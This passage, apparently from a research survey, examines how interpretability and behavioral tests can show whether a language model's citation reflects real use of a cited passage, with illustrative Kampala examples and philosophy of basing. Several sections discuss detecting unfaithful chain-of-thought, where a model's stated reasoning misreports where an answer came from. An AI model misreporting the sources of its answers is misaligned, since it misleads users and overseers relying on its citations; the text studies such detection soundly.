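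As a check, Bogdan and colleagues used resampling, which changes no activations. They generated 100 continuations from just before a sentence and 100 from just after it, then compared the results, leaving out continuations that began with a similar sentence. Because the model generates all the later text again each time, resampling measures the sentence's total effect, including its effect through later sentences.

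The two measures agreed only modestly. Their rank correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 texts but averaged 0.20, or 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this agreement substantial, since the methods measure different kinds of effect and resampling is noisy. But it is too weak to substitute one measure for the other when a single citation is in dispute.

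The total effect matters because a sentence can change the answer through reasoning that comes later. When asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, the model first reasoned toward 20. In its thirteenth sentence it began converting the number to decimal, which eventually led to the correct answer, 19. Forcing an answer immediately after that sentence didn't show its importance, because the model had not yet done the calculation. A cited passage could similarly start a line of reasoning that changes the answer only much later.

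Bogdan and colleagues warn that suppressing attention gives the model an unfamiliar kind of input, and that their analyses do not fully account for sentences with several sufficient causes. The second warning applies directly to the Uganda prompt.

Resampling every sentence takes a lot of computation. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) estimates the links from output probabilities alone, and the number of runs needed grows only in proportion to the number of parts in the reasoning.

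### Retrieval heads during reasoning

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) tested all three links in a simple task. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B had to count records scattered through a text of about 10,000 tokens. With reasoning switched on, the models listed the records one by one before giving the total.

Just before the model wrote each item, the researchers measured how much of each head's attention went to the next record in the prompt. They selected the heads with the highest scores on one set of randomly generated prompts and disabled them on a separate set. Using separate prompts avoids choosing heads that happened to matter only in the test prompts. The attention changes that Guo and colleagues tried on multi-step questions had this weakness.

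Disabling the selected heads raised the failure rate on the next item by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma, compared with 10 and 6.7 for random heads from the same layers. It raised the failure rate on the final count by 100 points in both models, but disabling random heads also raised that rate by 36.7 and 56.7 points. The effect on the next item is more specific to the selected heads, so it is better evidence that they carry information from the prompt into the reasoning.

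The researchers then kept the completed list and set activations to zero, either at the records in the prompt or at the list:

| Activations removed | Qwen3-8B, correct counts | Gemma-4-E4B, correct counts |
|---|---|---|
| Records in the prompt | 97% (unchanged) | 70% (unchanged) |
| Written list | 1% | 15% |

The model needed the original records to write the list, but not once the list was complete. In a citation test, the same pattern would make a passage look irrelevant at the final answer even though everything in the reasoning came from it. The result is unusually clear in the counting task because no model can know the number of records from training. If someone removed the reasoning about Uganda, however, the model could still recall "Kampala".

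Shan and colleagues also showed that activations at the reasoning positions carry information that affects what the model writes next. In unnumbered lists, they copied the activations at the end of one item into the end of the previous item. Qwen then skipped a record in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30, compared with 0 and 2 when they copied in the item's own activations. The copied activations contained both the model's progress through the list and the content of a record, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The result does support restoring activations as well as words when a test is meant to hold the reasoning fixed.

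### Comparing attribution graphs with stated reasoning

A sentence in the model's written reasoning, such as "The passage states that the capital is Kampala", describes where the model got the name, and that description may be false. Researchers have begun to use attribution graphs to look for cases where it is.

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) first used the graphs for an easier task, predicting whether a reasoning step is correct. Its classifier for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached an AUROC of 0.92 on generated arithmetic problems and 0.70 on school mathematics problems, while the best alternatives reached 0.76 and 0.63. But a correct step can still give the wrong source for its content.

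Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, aimed at faithfulness in the same model. Their detector, CIE-Scorer, works as follows:

1. In each sentence, select a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed.
2. Build a small attribution graph around these tokens, and use a trained network to summarize it as a vector. This is the internal description of the sentence.
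3. Average the model's activations over all the sentence's tokens in one middle layer. This is the external description.
4. Connect the sentence descriptions into one internal and one external graph, and calculate the distance between them. A large distance counts as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

On four sets of questions, CIE-Scorer matched human labels for 69 to 78 percent of reasoning texts. A language model that judged only the written text matched them for 53 to 74 percent. CIE-Scorer's advantage was about 16 points on logic questions and 17 on questions about common misconceptions, but much smaller on mathematics and biology.

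The labels are the main weakness. Annotators assigned them from signs in the text, such as steps that seem to justify an answer already chosen, and had no record of what had caused the answer. During training, the detector learned to give large distances to texts labeled unfaithful. A large distance therefore predicts the annotators' verdict and is not independent evidence that the computation differed from the text. Even the external description comes from the model's activations, not from the words alone.

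Shen and colleagues also scored behavioral tests against these labels. When they removed reasoning steps to see whether the answer changed, the results agreed with the annotators in only 37 to 72 percent of cases. This could mean that the behavioral test is poor, or that people can't reliably tell from a text whether its steps mattered. To detect false claims about a passage, a researcher would need labels based on interventions that trace where the stated fact came from.

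### When the intervention changes the mechanism

Interventions may not clearly show how a model uses its written reasoning either. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University (2026) found that altering a reasoning step can change how the model uses it. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as it added pairs of three-digit numbers in 256 standardized reasoning texts.

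For 111 + 435, the written reasoning first adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541. The researchers changed 511 to 611 in the second addition and checked whether the model wrote 641, as it would if it used the altered number. Across five kinds of step, the model followed such changes only 39.3 percent of the time on average. When it just had to copy the final sum, it followed the altered sum about half the time.

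The model could evidently detect many of the altered steps. When it could continue freely after one, it explicitly corrected the error in 73.3 percent of 60 texts that the researchers read. In another 23.3 percent, it reached the right answer by adding an unnecessary step or ignoring the error. The earlier result therefore may not mean that most of the written steps were for show.

Kang and colleagues therefore tested whether it also shifted its attention in response. They recorded attention patterns on 20 other problems and imposed them on the altered texts at the second addition:

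| Attention during the test | Model follows the altered number |
|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Fixed to patterns from unaltered texts | 73.3% |
| Fixed to patterns from altered texts | 14.7% |

Attention patterns from altered texts did not produce the increase, so fixing attention alone does not explain it. The model apparently read the number in ordinary runs but attended to it less when it conflicted with the rest of the text. If so, a simple edit to the step would underestimate how much the model normally relies on it.

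The 73.3 percent does not directly measure normal reliance, because the model would not on its own combine an altered number with ordinary attention. The detailed attention test also covered only one step of an easy task, and most other steps showed a weaker pattern or none.

For the Uganda prompt, this finding complicates any test that holds the reasoning fixed. If the passage now names Gulu but the reasoning still has it naming Kampala, the reasoning misquotes the passage. The model may check the passage again, follow the reasoning, or answer from memory. The result would partly measure how the model handles a conflict that did not exist in the original run. Changing the reasoning but not the passage creates the same problem.

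If the two city names have the same number of tokens, a researcher could run the test twice, once letting attention change and once imposing the original attention pattern. If the results agree, a shift in attention is unlikely to explain them. If they differ, the researcher can't simply take either one as the passage's effect in the original run. Another option is to patch in the middle layers. Kang and colleagues found that the model mostly followed an altered number when they introduced it in layers 5 to 19, but mostly kept its original result when they introduced it earlier or later. They suggest that the model checks for inconsistencies in the early layers.

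### Citations by reasoning models and search agents

As of October 2026, no published work appears to apply these internal tests to citations written by reasoning models or by search agents, which issue their own searches before answering. Van Dort and Heuss patched the components behind a citation marker, but they started the model's reply with the opening words of the answer, so the model could not reason in writing first.

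Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents, but only behaviorally. They disabled searching, supplied five fixed passages, and told the agents to write only sentences with citations. This made the comparison with the base model fair, but it excluded the written reasoning that the agents had learned to produce. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citation behavior may differ when the agents search for themselves.

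In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) saved transcripts in which GPT-5.4 had searched the web, changed one feature of a retrieved document, and had the model regenerate only the final answer, with the searches unchanged. A document received an average of 0.5 more citations per answer when it was presented with headings and lists instead of continuous prose, even though a competing document supported the same fact. They state that they measure visible credit, not reliance. When they repeated runs with identical input, 15 percent of the decisions about whether to cite a document changed, which is a reason for caution in any test of a single citation.

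Searching gives a passage another indirect way to influence the answer. A passage that mentions Kampala as the seat of Uganda's parliament might lead an agent to search for "Kampala capital", find a second page, and cite only that one. Deleting the first passage but keeping the later searches would hide its influence. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) addresses this by changing the documents an agent receives at a given step, which can alter its next query. The agent may also have had the answer in mind from the start. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines this possibility by removing the documents that support the answer and checking whether each query came from retrieved evidence or the agent's own guess.

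*From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports a similar behavioral test on three agents that take actions. Withholding one decisive record lowered the probability that they acted by 37 to 45 percentage points, but they still acted in about half of the cases. An internal test could examine what those remaining decisions depended on. For citations, a test could build on the design of Shan and colleagues. It would select the attention heads that attend to a passage while an open model reasons, disable them on new questions, and record the effects on the reasoning, the answer and the citation marker separately.

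## What does each kind of test miss?

All the tests described so far have trouble with overdetermined answers, which either the passage or parametric memory alone would have produced. Suppose a model gives "Kampala" a probability of 0.97 when the prompt contains the true passage and 0.94 when it doesn't. The passage barely changes the probability, but the model may still have copied the name from it.

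### One answer, two histories

To simplify the arithmetic, suppose "Gulu" is the only other candidate. The logit difference is then log(0.97/0.03), or about 3.5, with the passage and log(0.94/0.06), or about 2.8, without it. The figures below are invented, and they split each total between attention heads that copy the city's name from the passage and components that retrieve it from the weights.

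| Contribution to the logit difference | Passage present, name copied | Passage present, name recalled | Passage absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads reading "Kampala" in the passage | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Components recalling "Kampala" | 0.5 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Total | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.8 |

If the model copied the name, the copying kept the recall components from contributing more than 0.5. If the model recalled the name, the reading heads added almost nothing, and the word "Uganda" in the passage made recall slightly stronger. The output is the same in both cases, with or without the passage.

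*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates such cases with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit it together, either would have been enough to break it, which is overdetermination in the strict sense. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it breaks the bottle and preempts Billy's. In both cases, the bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock. The copied answer resembles preemption, because copying suppresses recall.

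It is unclear how often models work like this. Mueller notes that several causes of the same output in a neural network usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. Mueller also notes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated strict overdetermination in a large language model. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which information from the context and from memory traveled through largely separate attention circuits, and neither directly suppressed the other. Both sources might therefore contribute substantially to "Kampala" at once.

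### Five tests on the same answer

Deleting the passage only reproduces the two starting figures, 0.97 and 0.94. The resulting score, log(0.97/0.94) or 0.03, is the same whether the model copied the name or recalled it, so it can't show which happened.

Substitution can't rule out either one, because the model's choice between "Gulu" and "Kampala" shows only how it handles a conflict that wasn't in the original prompt.

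A knockout that hides the word "Kampala" from the last position can sometimes show whether the model copied the name from the passage or recalled it. If the model recalled the name, the logit difference falls by 0.2 and the probability stays at 0.96. If the model copied it and recall doesn't respond to the knockout, the logit difference falls to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62. A drop in probability that large rules out recall, provided that hiding other text doesn't cause a similar drop. But recall's contribution to the logit difference may instead rise to 2.8, as it does when the passage is absent. The probability is then 0.94, which is too close to 0.96 to rule out either explanation.

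Patching from the Gulu run makes a null result more informative. Suppose the reading heads' outputs from that run contribute 3.0 in favor of "Gulu". If the model had copied the name, patching them in would lower the logit difference to 0.5 − 3.0 = −2.5, making "Gulu" the likely answer. Recall would have to grow from 0.5 to 6.5 to cancel this change, so seeing no change is strong evidence against copying. A large change is harder to interpret. The heads might contribute only 0.2 when the passage agrees with memory but 3.0 in favor of "Gulu" when it doesn't. Patching would then lower the logit difference from 3.5 to 0.3, even though the heads had hardly affected the original answer.

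Direct logit attribution needs no second prompt and changes nothing in the run. It uses the fact that the final vector is a sum of the components' outputs. For each component,

direct contribution = (component's output / normalization factor) · (output vector for "Kampala" − output vector for "Gulu")

where a token's output vector is the list of weights that the model uses to compute its logit. In the example, this calculation would give the first two columns of the table, so it would distinguish a contribution of 3.0 from one of 0.2. It is the only one of the five tests that separates the two histories without an intervention.

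However, attention heads also deliver recalled facts to the last position, so the researcher has to divide each head's contribution among the positions it reads. The calculation counts only the component that writes the name into the final vector, not an earlier head that carried the name from the passage to the question. It also doesn't show whether memory directed the head to the name. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu add in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that the measurement becomes less reliable for components farther from the output.

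Later layers can also undo a contribution. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), Patrawala, Feng and colleagues compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in ordinary runs. In five of seven families of open models, adjacent layers tended to write partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, which is a reason to trust contributions from late layers more. In Llama 3.1 8B, brackets and digits were among the tokens with the most corrections. A model chooses a source's number at the opening bracket, so direct contributions to a citation marker may need particular care.

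### What happens after a component is disabled

In the knockout example, recall rose when the copied name disappeared. Researchers call this self-repair. When someone disables one component, later components change their outputs and partly make up for the loss.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how later layers compensate when an earlier layer's output is replaced. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they compared its direct effect on the most likely token with the total effect of replacing its output with outputs from other prompts. The total effect should be at least as large, because replacing a layer can also disrupt the layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller.

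The difference arose because a later attention layer sometimes increased its support for the answer, and late MLP layers that had been lowering the most likely token's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At that rate, disabling heads that contributed 3.0 to the logit for "Kampala" would lower it by only 0.9.

A toy model in the paper shows that the two responses imply different things about the original run. In this model, one component contributes *x* and a later component contributes *f*, so the output is *x* + *f*.

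- In erasure, *f* = −*x*. The output is zero with or without the component, so its contribution never reached the output.
- In self-repair, *f* = 0 while the component is intact, and *f* supplies the missing amount once it is gone. The original output came entirely from the component.

Disabling the component changes nothing in either case. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn against treating a small effect as a sign that a component is unimportant.

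Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurements to individual heads and to general text. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many late heads in several families of models showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, from almost none to enough to make the correct token more likely than it was before the head was disabled. An average rate of repair therefore helps little in a dispute about one citation.

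Part of the repair is a by-product of normalization. The model divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length. Disabling a head that agrees with the other components shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. On the tokens where each head mattered most, this restored about 30 percent of the head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda regard that figure as a rough indication. They also found single neurons with a large effect. In Llama-7B, the neuron that responded most repaired at least 10 percent of one head's effect in over 40 percent of the cases they examined. But the responsible neurons differed between prompts, so a researcher can't compile one list of neurons to disable in every test.

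### Backups and counterweights

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) searched for backup heads in GPT-2 small, using the task about John and Mary. Disabling the three main name-copying heads lowered the logit difference, which was originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Disabling the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

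The method measures how much each head matters while the main heads are working, measures it again with the main heads disabled, and ranks the heads by the increase. It identified the known backup heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. The score fell to about 0.40 when the heads disabled were other sets of three whose loss did similar damage, so the method was not just detecting heads that respond to any disturbance.

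Ahmad and colleagues question the idea that such components switch on when others fail. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the effect. Instead of disabling these neurons, they varied their signal in steps and measured how later components responded. For 68 of 81 components, the response was close to a straight line:

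contribution = baseline + γλ

Here λ is 1 for the original signal, 0 when the signal no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it is reversed. The slope γ is fixed for each component and was negative for 52 of the 68. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 components counterweights. They already opposed the main neurons in the unaltered run, and their opposition weakened as the signal weakened. The result may not extend to citations, because Ahmad and colleagues had selected components connected with words for truth and falsehood. But in GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test also behaved as counterweights.

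This disagreement affects how to interpret a test of a cited passage. If disabling the reading heads has only a small effect, the heads may have contributed little to "Kampala". They may instead have contributed a good deal, but later components acted as counterweights and kept much of it from reaching the output. Or the heads' contribution may have reached the output in full, and dormant backups in later components replaced it with recall only after the intervention. Reducing the heads' output in small steps could help separate the last two cases, because a counterweight should respond from the first step, while a backup might not respond until the signal is nearly gone.

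### Pairing interventions

A second intervention can remove some of this ambiguity. The next table continues the Kampala example, assuming that the model can answer from either source alone.

| Intervention | Logit difference if copied | Logit difference if recalled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Disable the reading heads | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Disable the recall components | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Disable both | 0 | 0 |
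| Disable the reading heads and freeze recall at its original output | 0.5 | 3.3 |

Disabling both sets of components together lowers the logit difference by 3.5. The effects of disabling each set separately add up to only 1.2 if the model copied the name and 1.1 if it recalled it. This shows that the model has two routes to the answer, but not which one it used. Freezing recall does distinguish the two cases, because recall can then no longer compensate for the disabled heads.

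Freezing can also understate the passage's role. If a component that seems to recall the name is actually passing on what an earlier head took from the passage, its frozen output still contains "Kampala". Freezing also puts the model in a state it never reaches on its own, with heads disabled but later outputs unchanged. To limit such side effects, Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the normalization factors, avoiding replacing a head's output with zeros, and using path patching where possible. Mueller recommends injecting activations, as denoising does, as well as removing them.

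Testing each link of a route separately does not show that the passage caused the answer. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who ducks to avoid a falling boulder. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the boulder did not save the hiker's life. Similarly, a passage listing several Ugandan cities might make "Gulu" more likely, which causes a later component to correct for this by making "Kampala" more likely. Both links would pass a causal test, even though the passage did not help produce the answer overall.

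### The tests compared

The table assumes the researcher wants to explain one answer, "Kampala", to the prompt with the true passage. The costs for ContextCite and substitution come from Abbas and colleagues.

| Test | What changes | Positive result | Null result | Main source of error | Access | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The passage disappears | The passage made the answer more likely | The answer didn't need the passage | Memory or another passage replaces it | Text, plus token probabilities for a graded score | One run per passage; 32 to 256 runs for ContextCite |
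| Substitution | The passage states a false fact | The passage can override memory | Memory can override the passage | The conflict changes which source the model follows | Text | One new answer |
| Attention weights | Nothing | A head read the passage | That head did not read that position | The head may copy nothing useful | Activations | No extra run |
| Attention knockout | Later positions can't read the passage | The blocked route supported the answer | The answer didn't need that route | Leakage through other words; self-repair | Full control of the model | One run per group of layers |
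| Activation patching | One activation comes from another prompt | The component responds to the difference between the prompts and affects the answer | That component alone makes no difference | Choice of prompts; self-repair | Full control of the model | One run per component |
| Direct logit attribution | Nothing | A component wrote support for the answer | It may have acted through later components | Later layers cancel or transform the output | Activations and weights | One run |
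| Attribution graph | A copy replaces the MLP layers | The copy has a path from the passage to the answer | The path is absent or ends in an error | Frozen attention; differences between copy and model | Full control, plus trained transcoders | One graph per token, after costly training |
| Joint ablation | Two routes fail together | The routes can replace each other | The routes act independently | Damage to unrelated functions | Full control of the model | A few runs per pair of routes |

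Learned scores such as AT2, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, don't have their own row because their meaning depends on the test that supplied their training data. For AT2, that test was deletion. AT2 also needs access to the attention weights and a set of training examples for each model.

### Model size and access

The internal evidence comes mainly from small and medium-sized open models. Van Dort and Heuss patched a citation marker in one model with 8 billion parameters, and most of the work on passage-reading heads used models of about the same size. The four studies of self-repair above relied mostly on models with at most 9 billion parameters. The main exception is Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size Anthropic has not published. Anthropic's own researchers made the graphs of that model. Behavioral tests cover much larger systems, including Command R+ with 104 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-5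 models.

Outsiders can't run internal tests on a closed model because its developer keeps the weights and activations private. They can't run some behavioral tests either. Abbas and colleagues needed the probability of particular tokens with and without the passages, which they say closed frontier models don't provide. An outsider can still delete or edit a passage, generate new answers several times, and compare them. This can detect a change from "Kampala" to "Gulu", but detecting a fall in probability from 0.97 to 0.94 would take many more samples. Recent closed models may also rely on passages and memory differently than the small open ones do. Abbas and colleagues found that the share of claims from memory differed about twofold between two open models of similar size, so results from one model family don't reliably predict results from another.

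### Calibrating a test on known cases

A researcher can check an internal test on answers whose origin is known before applying it to the Kampala example. For answers that must come from the passage, the researcher can use invented facts. If the passage contains "Velora is the capital of Ostrania" and the model can't name the city without the passage, a correct answer depends on it. For answers that must come from memory, the researcher can use familiar facts and leave the passage in the prompt, but block every position after the passage from attending to it in every layer.

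If the reading heads contribute about 3.0 for invented facts and 0.1 for blocked passages, a contribution of 2.9 for Kampala would suggest copying. The researcher should use some questions to set the threshold and others to measure the error rate.

This comparison may be too easy, though. A test could pass it by detecting that the passage is unreadable, or that "Velora" is an unfamiliar word. A better design would use invented facts throughout:

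1. Write several hundred facts about invented countries, and train a copy of the model on a random half of them.
2. Supply passages for the untaught half. Correct answers there come from the passage.
3. Ask about the taught half with readable passages that discuss the country but omit its capital. Correct answers there come from memory.
4. Check that the test separates these two groups on new questions, then apply it to taught facts whose passages do state the capital.

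Only the final step produces overdetermined answers, and what caused them is still unknown. They may depend on both sources, or on a mechanism that neither comparison group uses. The model may also store facts from a short extra round of training differently from facts it saw many times in its original training. Calibration therefore measures the error rate for the clear cases, and applying that rate to the rest is a reasoned extrapolation.

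No published study appears to have carried out this whole procedure for citations, but several have done related work. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared the hidden states of nine models (7 to 32 billion parameters) with and without a supplied document. The documents were Wikipedia passages. The researchers counted those from before March 2017 as seen in training and those from after February 2018 as unseen. Their classifier separated the two groups with an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.95, while measures based on the text's probability reached at most 0.60.

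Yu and colleagues state that this does not establish the source of any individual answer, since a model trained on a document may still use the copy in the prompt. The labels are also uncertain, because models released in 2024 may well have been trained on many of the later passages too. When they patched a single position, the classifier's performance barely changed. They attribute this to recovery in later layers, so this is another case in which a null result from patching is weak evidence.

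Other researchers have trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) gets its labels from prompts that contradict what the model has learned. An answer that follows the prompt is labeled contextual, and one that follows the model's earlier knowledge is labeled parametric. The probe is trained only on these conflicts, so its accuracy on the true Uganda passage is unknown.

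In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) used prompts whose claims agreed with the model's memory, varied how authoritative the claims sounded, and located the corresponding directions in the activations. To test whether these directions also worked when the claim and memory conflicted, they swapped natural activation values along them in prompts with a conflict. This reproduced 30 to 68 percent of authority's effect on which source the model followed. However, a direction learned on a different task closed only 9 percent of the gap, compared with 57 percent for one learned on the same task. A test calibrated on capitals may therefore fail on dates or medical claims.

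Asking the model takes less work, but its report also needs calibration. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) lets a model answer, alters some of its stored activations, and then asks where the answer came from. The paper considers the hypothesis that the model only checks whether the answer fits what it learned in training. If so, a model that had copied "Kampala" from the passage might still report that the name came from memory.

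### The missing comparison

Researchers have not yet compared internal and behavioral tests on one set of labeled claims. Abbas and colleagues have suitable claims, labeled by substitution, but they did not run the methods that read attention or hidden states. They measured only the output, and output probabilities computed with the passages present did no better than chance. They concluded from this that a detector that reads the model's state while it writes is measuring the wrong quantity. But attention heads might distinguish the two sources even when both lead to the same confident prediction.

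A study could run retrieval-head scores, AT2, MIRAGE, direct logit attribution and attention knockout on the same claims as deletion and ContextCite. The most useful test cases would be facts that the model can state without the passages, because a method can't succeed on those just by recognizing what the model knows. Only 29 such claims by Qwen2.5-7B came from memory, so the study would need many more questions. Even with all 425 of that model's classified claims, the uncertainty interval for ContextCite's AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.61.

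Researchers should run the internal methods on the original prompts, before replacing any values. In the edited prompts, an answer from memory contains a number that no longer appears in any passage, so simple word matching could identify it without measuring whether the model used the passage. With the original prompts, each method would have to predict whether the model follows the passage or its memory once the two disagree. A method could get that prediction wrong and still be right about where the original answer came from, so the comparison would also need the invented and blocked cases, where the answer's origin doesn't depend on how the model resolves a conflict.

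## When does causal influence amount to basing?

A passage can cause an answer without being the reason for it. Philosophers call the relation missing in such cases the basing relation. *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines it as the relation between a belief and a reason for which someone holds that belief.

In *Believing For a Reason*, Turri (2011) describes a juror who has followed a whole trial and has excellent evidence that the defendant is guilty. She ignores the evidence, flips a coin, and believes he is guilty because it lands heads. She has a good reason to believe he is guilty, but she believes it for a bad one. Similarly, in post-rationalization, the passage gives good support for "Kampala", but the model produced the answer without relying on the passage.

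*Epistemic Reasons II* (Sylvan, 2016) describes someone whose brain lesion gives her groundless beliefs. The lesion is a reason why she has these beliefs, but she has no reasons of her own for them. Patching can show that a passage is a reason why a model answered "Kampala". Whether the model answered for that reason depends on what basing requires, which philosophers disagree about.

### A deviant causal chain

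Most theories of basing are causal. Schönherr (2022) calls their common thesis Basing Causalism, which holds that a belief is based on a reason only if the reason is part of the belief's causal history. Turri defends this thesis by arguing that reasons make a difference. If you learned that eyewitness testimony had no effect on whether or how strongly a juror believed the defendant was guilty, you would conclude that the testimony was not her reason for the belief.

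Turri also imagines a butcher who can judge the weight of meat by eye and who sees the reading on a scale at the same time. Both indicate that a slab weighs about 25 pounds, but he forms his belief for only one of these reasons. Something has to explain which one, and Turri thinks only causation can. The Kampala case is similar because the passage and the model's memory support the same answer.

Causation is not enough for basing. In an example by Alvin Plantinga, you suddenly see Sylvia, become flustered, and spill hot tea on your leg. You then believe that your leg hurts. Your belief that you see Sylvia helped cause this belief but is not your evidence for it. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

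A passage could cause an answer through a similar chain:

1. The passage says "Kampala is the capital of Uganda". Its word "Uganda", together with the same word in the question, strongly activates the model's representation of the country.
2. That representation triggers recall of "Kampala" from the weights.
3. The model answers "Kampala" and cites the passage.

The citation is faithful under Wallat and colleagues' formal definition, because the passage supports the answer and had a causal impact on it. But the model did not use the statement that Kampala is the capital. A passage saying only that Uganda exports coffee might have had the same effect. This causal chain is hypothetical, although Geva and colleagues found that recall begins at the subject's name.

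Only some changes to the passage would expose the chain. The invented figures below give the logit of "Kampala" minus the logit of "Jinja", a Ugandan city that none of the passages mentions. The difference is 1 when the model is given only the question.

| Passage | Model uses the stated fact | "Uganda" prompts recall | Model copies any city name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kampala is the capital of Uganda. | 4 | 4 | 4 |
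| (deleted) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lusaka is the capital of Zambia. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gulu is the capital of Uganda. | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Uganda exports coffee. | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Kampala is the capital of Zambia. | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Deleting the passage or replacing it with one about Lusaka gives the same result in every column. As with patching, we can distinguish the explanations only by using passages that keep one of the two names and change or remove the other. The sentence about coffee has the advantage of not contradicting the model's memory.

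If the coffee sentence raises the difference to 4, the word "Uganda" is enough to prompt the answer, but the model may still have copied the answer from the passage when the passage supplied it. Patching from the Gulu run is still the more direct test of the original prompt.

### Attempts to exclude deviant chains

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kevin McCain's theory, which defines causes by interventions and so comes closest to the methods used on language models. In McCain's theory, a belief is based on a set of reasons if each reason is an actual and direct cause of the belief, and together they would sustain it even if all its other direct causes were set to zero. Seeing Sylvia is not a direct cause of your belief about your leg, so it is not a basis for that belief.

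McCain accepts that, on his account, basing does not carry through a chain of inferences. If Sally infers B from A and then C from B, her belief in C depends on A but is not based on it. Similarly, a reasoning model that reads the passage, writes "the capital is Kampala" and then answers would base its answer on the sentence it wrote and not on the passage.

Directness is also hard to define inside a transformer. If each component counts as a separate link, only the last ones to write to the residual stream cause the answer directly, so no passage is ever a basis. If the whole model counts as one link, even the chain through "Uganda" is direct. Turri raises a similar objection about humans, since electrical and chemical events always come between the senses and a belief.

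His own solution is that a belief is based on a reason only if the reason causes the belief in a way that manifests one of the person's cognitive traits, which are dispositions to form or sustain beliefs in certain circumstances. Examples are trusting what others say or drawing a familiar kind of inference. In his example of manifestation, a microwave oven manifests its power to boil water when its microwaves boil a cup of water, but not when they set fire to a badly insulated wire and the fire boils the water.

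Ye (2020) objects in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* that a deviant causal chain can be perfectly regular. Joe runs whenever he believes he is late for class, and whenever he runs, he believes that he is running. His belief that he is late therefore reliably causes his belief that he is running, but is not the basis for it. Vahid also argues against using dispositions to exclude deviant chains in *Dispositions and the problem of the basing relation*.

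The chain through "Uganda" resembles Joe's case more than the fire in the microwave. A model may recall a capital whenever its country is mentioned, which would be one of its most dependable habits. Turri could reply that this is the wrong kind of habit. He says the person who spills the tea has no disposition to trust that Sylvia's presence indicates pain, and a model that recalls "Kampala" at any mention of Uganda isn't trusting the passage either. This seems to be the better reading of his theory, but it makes the result depend on how one describes the habit.

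Ye focuses on why a reason causes a belief, rather than the route by which it does so. On this account, a belief is based on a reason if the reason causes the belief, and does so because the person believes that the reason supports it. In Ye's analogy, pressing a mouse button triggers movement on the screen, but the engineers who built the computer set it up so that the button would have this effect. Believing that a reason supports a conclusion is likewise supposed to set up the conditions that let the reason cause the belief.

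Ye rejects a simpler theory on which the reason and the belief about support just act together. The difference between the two theories is testable in a language model, at least in principle. Suppose a researcher has found an internal representation that the passage supports the answer. Let Y be the logit difference between "Kampala" and "Gulu", K and G the passages naming each city, and "on" and "off" the states of the representation. Then

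interaction = [Y(K, on) − Y(G, on)] − [Y(K, off) − Y(G, off)]

If changing the passage shifts the logit difference by 6 when the representation is intact and by 1 when it is suppressed, the interaction is 5, and the passage has most of its effect because of the representation. If the representation only adds a fixed amount to the logit for "Kampala", changing the passage shifts the difference by 6 whether or not the representation is suppressed, and the interaction is zero. That result fits the simpler theory but not Ye's.

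A positive interaction would not be conclusive, because it could also come from a component that detects "Uganda" in both the passage and the question and enables the copying heads whenever the names match. Entity matching of this kind seems to influence citation markers. A passage saying that Kampala is *not* the capital of Uganda would help distinguish entity matching from basing, because the names still match but the passage no longer supports the answer.

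### Reasons that would have been enough

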